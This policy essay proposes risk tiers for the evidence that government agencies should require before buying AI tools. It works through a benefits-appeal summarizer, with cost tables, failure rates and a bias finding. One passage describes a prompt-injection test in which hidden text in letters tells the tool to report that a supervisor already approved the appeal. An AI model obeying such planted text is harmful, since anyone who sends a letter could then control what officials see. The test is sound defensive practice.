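The tiers below combine these proposals with the evidence on tests, audits and contracts. No government or standards body has adopted them, and the sample sizes are illustrative, but matching review to risk has precedents. San José approves low-risk AI purchases without a full review, and the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) reserves full review for medium- and high-risk systems.

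What matters is who gets hurt when the product is wrong and nobody at the agency notices:

- Tier 1, internal drafting aid: staff check the output against the source before anyone relies on it, so an error mostly costs them time.
- Tier 2, public-facing information: a member of the public may act on a wrong answer before any official sees it.
- Tier 3, high-impact use: the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety.

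Every tier has the same core:

| Core item | Who produces it | Who pays | When it is due | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of use: the task, the users, the people affected and the forbidden uses | Agency | Agency | Before the solicitation | Which tier applies |
| System description: the upstream model and version, instructions, data, tools and filters | Vendor | Vendor | With the bid | Whether the tests cover the product on offer |
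| Task test results, including every serious failure | Vendor on practice cases, agency on held-back ones | Each for its own test | After the agency picks finalists, before the award | Whether to buy |
| Known limits | Vendor, with additions from the agency's test | Vendor | With the bid, revised after the tests | Which cases to keep away from the product |
| Change and incident notices | Vendor | Vendor | Throughout the contract | Whether to continue, restrict or suspend use |

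Tier 1 needs nothing more. The higher tiers add evidence, and the agency pays for nearly all of it:

| Tier | Added item | Who produces it | Who pays | When it is due | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Larger held-back test: 300 real questions in tier 2, about 1,000 past cases in tier 3 | Agency | Agency or a shared body | Before the award | Which topics or cases the product may handle |
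| 2 and 3 | Red-team report, from about 40 hours of work | Tester whom the agency approves | Agency, for the winner only | Before launch | Which safeguards to add |
| 2 and 3 | A way to report errors and reach a person | Agency | Agency | At launch | Whether to correct or suspend the product |
| 3 | Impact assessment | Agency, with facts from the vendor | Agency | Before the award | Whether an official will accept the risk |
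| 3 | Comparison with existing staff, and results by group | Agency | Agency or a shared body | With the larger test | Whether the product would make decisions worse, and for whom |
| 3 | Independent check of the test | Auditor whom the vendor didn't choose | Agency or an audit pool | After choosing a winner, before live use | Whether to believe the results |
| 3 | Supervised trial | Agency and vendor | Agency | Before live use | How the product changes people's decisions |
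| 3 | Procedure for human review and appeal | Agency | Agency | Before live use | Whether the agency can correct its mistakes |

Other legal duties still apply, such as security authorization for a cloud service. TAIRC also notes that covered technology in federal procurement must be accessible to people with disabilities, so an agency should check that staff who use a screen reader can operate the product.

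The core should apply to free trials too. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit, spoke with more than fifty practitioners and experts for *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* and found that AI often reaches agencies through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features added to existing tools. Change notices matter even in tier 1, because Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, heard from cities whose software vendors had added generative AI, often without notifying them.

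### A tool for appeal letters

Suppose a state agency receives 20,000 letters a year from people appealing decisions about their benefits. A twelve-person firm sells a tool that uses another developer's model to summarize such letters. The contract would bring the firm $150,000 a year, including $30,000 in profit.

The agency writes the statement of use first. Clerks will use each summary to draft an acknowledgment that lists the decision the person is appealing and the reasons given. They will read the letter before sending the acknowledgment. The officers who decide appeals will get the letter, not the summary, and nobody may use the tool to rank appeals or reject late ones. This use is in tier 1. If officers began reading summaries in place of letters, the use would move to tier 3, even though the software hadn't changed.

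The firm's two-page system description, with the developer's model card attached, names version 2.4 of the tool and the September release of the upstream model. It also states that the tool reads only the scanned letter, cannot open the claimant's file, and has had no further training.

The agency picks two finalists and gives each 100 letters from closed appeals for practice, with personal details removed. The firm runs its tool on the letters and pays a retired appeals officer $100 an hour to grade the summaries, at 15 minutes each. The tool seriously fails on four letters by leaving out a decision or a reason for appealing. Three of the four are among the 12 letters that contest two decisions, and in those three the tool summarized only the first decision. The firm rewrites an instruction to fix this and lists such letters as a known limit.

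| Part of the evidence file | Staff hours | Outside cost |
|---|---|---|
| System description | 6 | None |
| Known limits | 4 | None |
| Plan for notices and retests | 4 | None |
| Running the practice letters and sorting the failures | 10 | $100 for the upstream model |
| Grading | None | $2,500 |
| Answering the agency's questions | 6 | None |
| Total | 30 | $2,600 |

At $150 an hour for staff time, the whole file costs the firm $7,100.

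The agency then runs its own test on 200 letters that neither finalist has seen. An experienced clerk lists the points that each summary must include, which takes 12 minutes a letter, or 40 hours in total. Checking a summary against the list takes three minutes, so each product adds ten hours. Testing both finalists therefore takes 60 hours, worth $9,000 at the same rate. The agency can reuse the lists next year.

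The solicitation allowed at most four serious failures in the 200 letters. A tool that fails on 5 percent of letters would have less than a 3 percent chance of passing, while one that fails on 1 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. The firm's tool failed on three letters, two of which contest more than one decision. Its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 60 to 860 letters a year, which is tolerable only because a clerk reads every letter.

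The agency awards a conditional six-month contract for $75,000. This follows the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) handout for buyers, which recommends a short first term, renewal based on results, and a right to leave with 60 to 90 days' notice. Clerks will not use the tool for letters that contest two decisions. Each week a supervisor will spend two and a half hours comparing ten random summaries with the letters. The agency will renew if no more than seven of the 260 summaries checked over the six months have a serious failure. When the upstream model changes, the firm must tell the agency and rerun the practice letters.

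The agency would have stopped the purchase after five serious failures or a single summary containing another claimant's details. It also planted hidden text in ten extra letters, telling the tool to report that a supervisor had already approved the appeal. Repeating this in any summary would also have stopped the purchase, because it would have shown that anyone who sent a letter could control what the clerk saw. In each case, the firm would have had one retest on new letters after fixing the problem. If it failed again, the agency would have turned to the other finalist.

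### When the tool recommends decisions

A year later, the agency wants the tool to recommend whether to uphold each decision, overturn it or hold a hearing. This is a tier 3 use, and the earlier test results barely help. Those tests counted the reasons missing from summaries, but a tool can summarize a letter perfectly and still recommend the wrong outcome. The tool must now also read the claimant's file and the benefit rules, so the firm has to write a new system description.

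The agency needs to know how often the tool would wrongly recommend upholding a denial, and how often its own staff already make that mistake. It could have two officers decide 1,000 closed appeals again. At half an hour per appeal for each officer, that would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000, as much as a year of the contract.

It would be cheaper to review only the appeals where the tool disagrees with the original decision, plus a random 100 where they agree. If the tool and the original decision disagree on 150, the officers review 250 appeals in 250 hours, for $37,500. This method can miss mistakes that the tool and the staff both make. Even if the officers find nothing wrong in the 100, about 3 percent of the 850 agreed appeals, or 25, could still be wrong. But the agency was already making those mistakes, so they wouldn't make the tool worse than the current process.

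Suppose the review finds this:

| Appeals | Wrongly upheld by staff | Tool wrongly recommends upholding |
|---|---|---|
| 120 from people who wrote in limited English | 4 | 14 |
| 880 others | 16 | 3 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 17 |

The tool makes slightly fewer of these errors than the staff overall, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that. But among people with limited English it makes more than three times as many. At 20,000 appeals a year, it would make about 280 wrong recommendations to uphold in that group, compared with about 80 wrong decisions by staff. The agency should not buy the tool for this use. It can keep using it for acknowledgments, but should check whether those summaries have the same weakness.

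Even if the results had been good, the agency would have needed an auditor to regrade a sample, at about $15,000. It would also have spent perhaps 80 hours on the impact assessment and paid the firm for 60 hours of help. Together with the test, these items would have cost $73,500, about half a year's contract price, not counting the red-team report and the supervised trial. In the trial, each officer would record a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation. The agency could then count how often officers changed their minds and check whether the changes were right.

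### Too light for serious harm?

Michigan's experience suggests that even small tests would prevent some of the worst failures, although critics could say that a few hundred test cases are far too few for a product that can take away someone's income. Kim and Kesari recount that the state signed a $47 million contract in 2013 for a system that checked unemployment claims for fraud. By 2015 the system had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. They put its false-positive rate at 93 percent and found no meaningful contract terms on independent performance audits. If 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have included about 19 wrong ones, which a reviewer could have discovered in a few days.

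The criticism is valid for rare failures. A tool that passes 1,000 cases without a serious error could still make 60 such errors a year in 20,000 appeals. The agency has to rely on human review, appeals and the power to suspend the tool to deal with these errors, so tier 3 includes those safeguards. The minimum set isn't enough for products where one undetected error could kill someone, such as software that sets drug doses. Those products need the stricter rules that already apply in their fields.

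### Still too heavy for a small firm?

A firm that wins one bid in four has to prepare four bids for each $150,000 contract it wins. Of the $7,100 it spends on a safety file, $2,100 covers the description, limits and notice plan, which it can reuse. The other $5,000 covers testing and answering questions for one agency. If every bidder had to do this agency-specific work, four bids would cost the firm $22,100, nearly three-quarters of a year's profit on the contract it wins.

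If agencies ask only finalists to test, and the firm is a finalist in two of four bids, its total cost falls to $12,100. Agencies can reduce this further by supplying the lists of required points with the practice letters. Writing the lists takes an agency 20 hours and costs $3,000. Each finalist's own staff can then do the grading in five hours, saving $1,750, so with two finalists the total savings exceed the cost of the lists. The firm's total would then be $8,600.

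That is still a lot for a firm that would earn only $15,000 from a six-month first term. Short terms protect agencies from bad products but leave small vendors less time to recover the cost of their evidence. An agency could compensate by paying each finalist a fixed sum for its tests, perhaps $3,000.

### Judging the evidence, and gaming it

Many agencies lack the staff to judge technical evidence, and small school districts are especially vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes thousands of districts negotiating separately with sophisticated vendors, often without the expertise to assess claims about accuracy.

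The tier 1 test requires little of such a buyer. A clerk who has handled appeals for years can tell, without training in AI, whether a summary left out a reason. A small agency may need a few days of help with choosing the sample, planting hidden instructions and interpreting the numbers. Tier 3 is much harder. Sanchez-Graells doubts that contracts can protect the public when buyers are weak, and wants an independent authority to approve AI purchases. Such an authority could help with high-impact uses, but if it had to approve drafting aids too, small vendors would probably wait months for approval.

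Vendors will also learn what the set rewards, and may tune their products to the practice letters or describe known limits too vaguely to be useful. The held-back letters expose such tuning. Vague descriptions become risky for the vendor if the contract lets the agency suspend payment when it finds a serious weakness that the vendor knew about and left out.

Choosing too low a tier is a greater danger, because it lets the vendor avoid a hard test and gets the program office its tool sooner. An official outside the program office should confirm the tier. After a few months, the agency should also check how people use the product. For example, if the records system shows that clerks opened only 40 percent of the letters they acknowledged, most acknowledgments went out without the check that justified putting the tool in tier 1.

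### Which costs to move

The vendor should pay for evidence about its own product and how that product has failed, because it knows these best. For example, only the vendor can tell an agency that it rewrote an instruction last week. The agency should pay for evidence about its own cases, because only the agency has the letters and it can give every bidder the same test.

Shared bodies should do the work that every buyer would otherwise repeat. One page on each common upstream model, listing its versions, published limits and retirement dates, would save hundreds of vendors from compiling the same facts. A shared body could also write the standard notice terms, maintain practice cases and run a pool of auditors. Similarly, Chile's national digital agency built an internal sandbox to test vendors' claims before full deployment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk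 “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

American states could adopt common terms through NASPO ValuePoint, an existing program in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join. Kim and Kesari analyzed a dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four-fifths came through the program. If the lead state's contract included the core items, a small vendor could describe its system once for dozens of buyers, but a bad clause would spread just as widely.

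States can also find small suppliers before planning a particular purchase. Georgia invited firms to qualify for a pool that agencies can use for AI work. Open Contracting Partnership reports that the pool has nineteen providers, many of them smaller vendors that do less business with government. A state could collect each firm's system description when the firm joins such a pool, and leave the testing until an agency has a specific use.

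### Should small firms be exempt?

Some would go further and excuse small firms from the tier 3 requirements, and they have a serious case. Suppose a county hears 300 benefits appeals a year and takes nine months to answer each one. A small firm offers a $15,000 tool that might halve the wait. A 1,000-case test would require more than three years' worth of appeals, and the tier 3 evidence would cost about five times as much as the tool, so the requirement would in practice ban it. If the tool is at least as good as the county's staff, the ban helps nobody and keeps people waiting for money they are owed.

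The ban would also favor large suppliers, which aren't necessarily safer. Michigan bought its faulty system under a $47 million contract. Kim and Kesari observe that after a failure, governments often turn to more established vendors and sign longer contracts. Other laws already treat small companies differently, such as through the EU AI Act's simplified documentation and the Illinois audit law's revenue threshold.

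But this argument is about small purchases, and an exemption for small firms would also cover large ones. A twelve-person firm can sell a tool to a state that decides 20,000 appeals a year, and a giant company can sell one to the county. If affecting few people justifies lighter evidence, it does so regardless of the vendor's size. A large company could also use the exemption by selling through a small reseller. Categories meant for newcomers can include established companies, as the Pentagon's "nontraditional" category does with Microsoft.

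An exemption would also most help firms whose products would fail the test. Careful small vendors would lose their best chance to prove that their products are better, and buyers might start to assume that any small vendor's product is untested. High-impact uses should therefore have no exemption, whatever the vendor's size. Instead, the agency or a shared body should pay for most of the evidence.

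For the county, that means finding partners. Ten similar counties under the same state rules would together have 3,000 appeals a year, and each would pay $7,350 of the $73,500. Each would still need a short test on its own cases. A county without partners could use the tool only to draft acknowledgments, or run it in the background and hide its recommendations from officers until they have issued their decisions. The tool then can't affect anyone's benefits, so the vendor needs to supply only the core evidence, and every appeal adds a case to the larger test. At 300 appeals a year, that test would take more than three years, and if the tool turns out to be good, people in that county will have waited longer than necessary.
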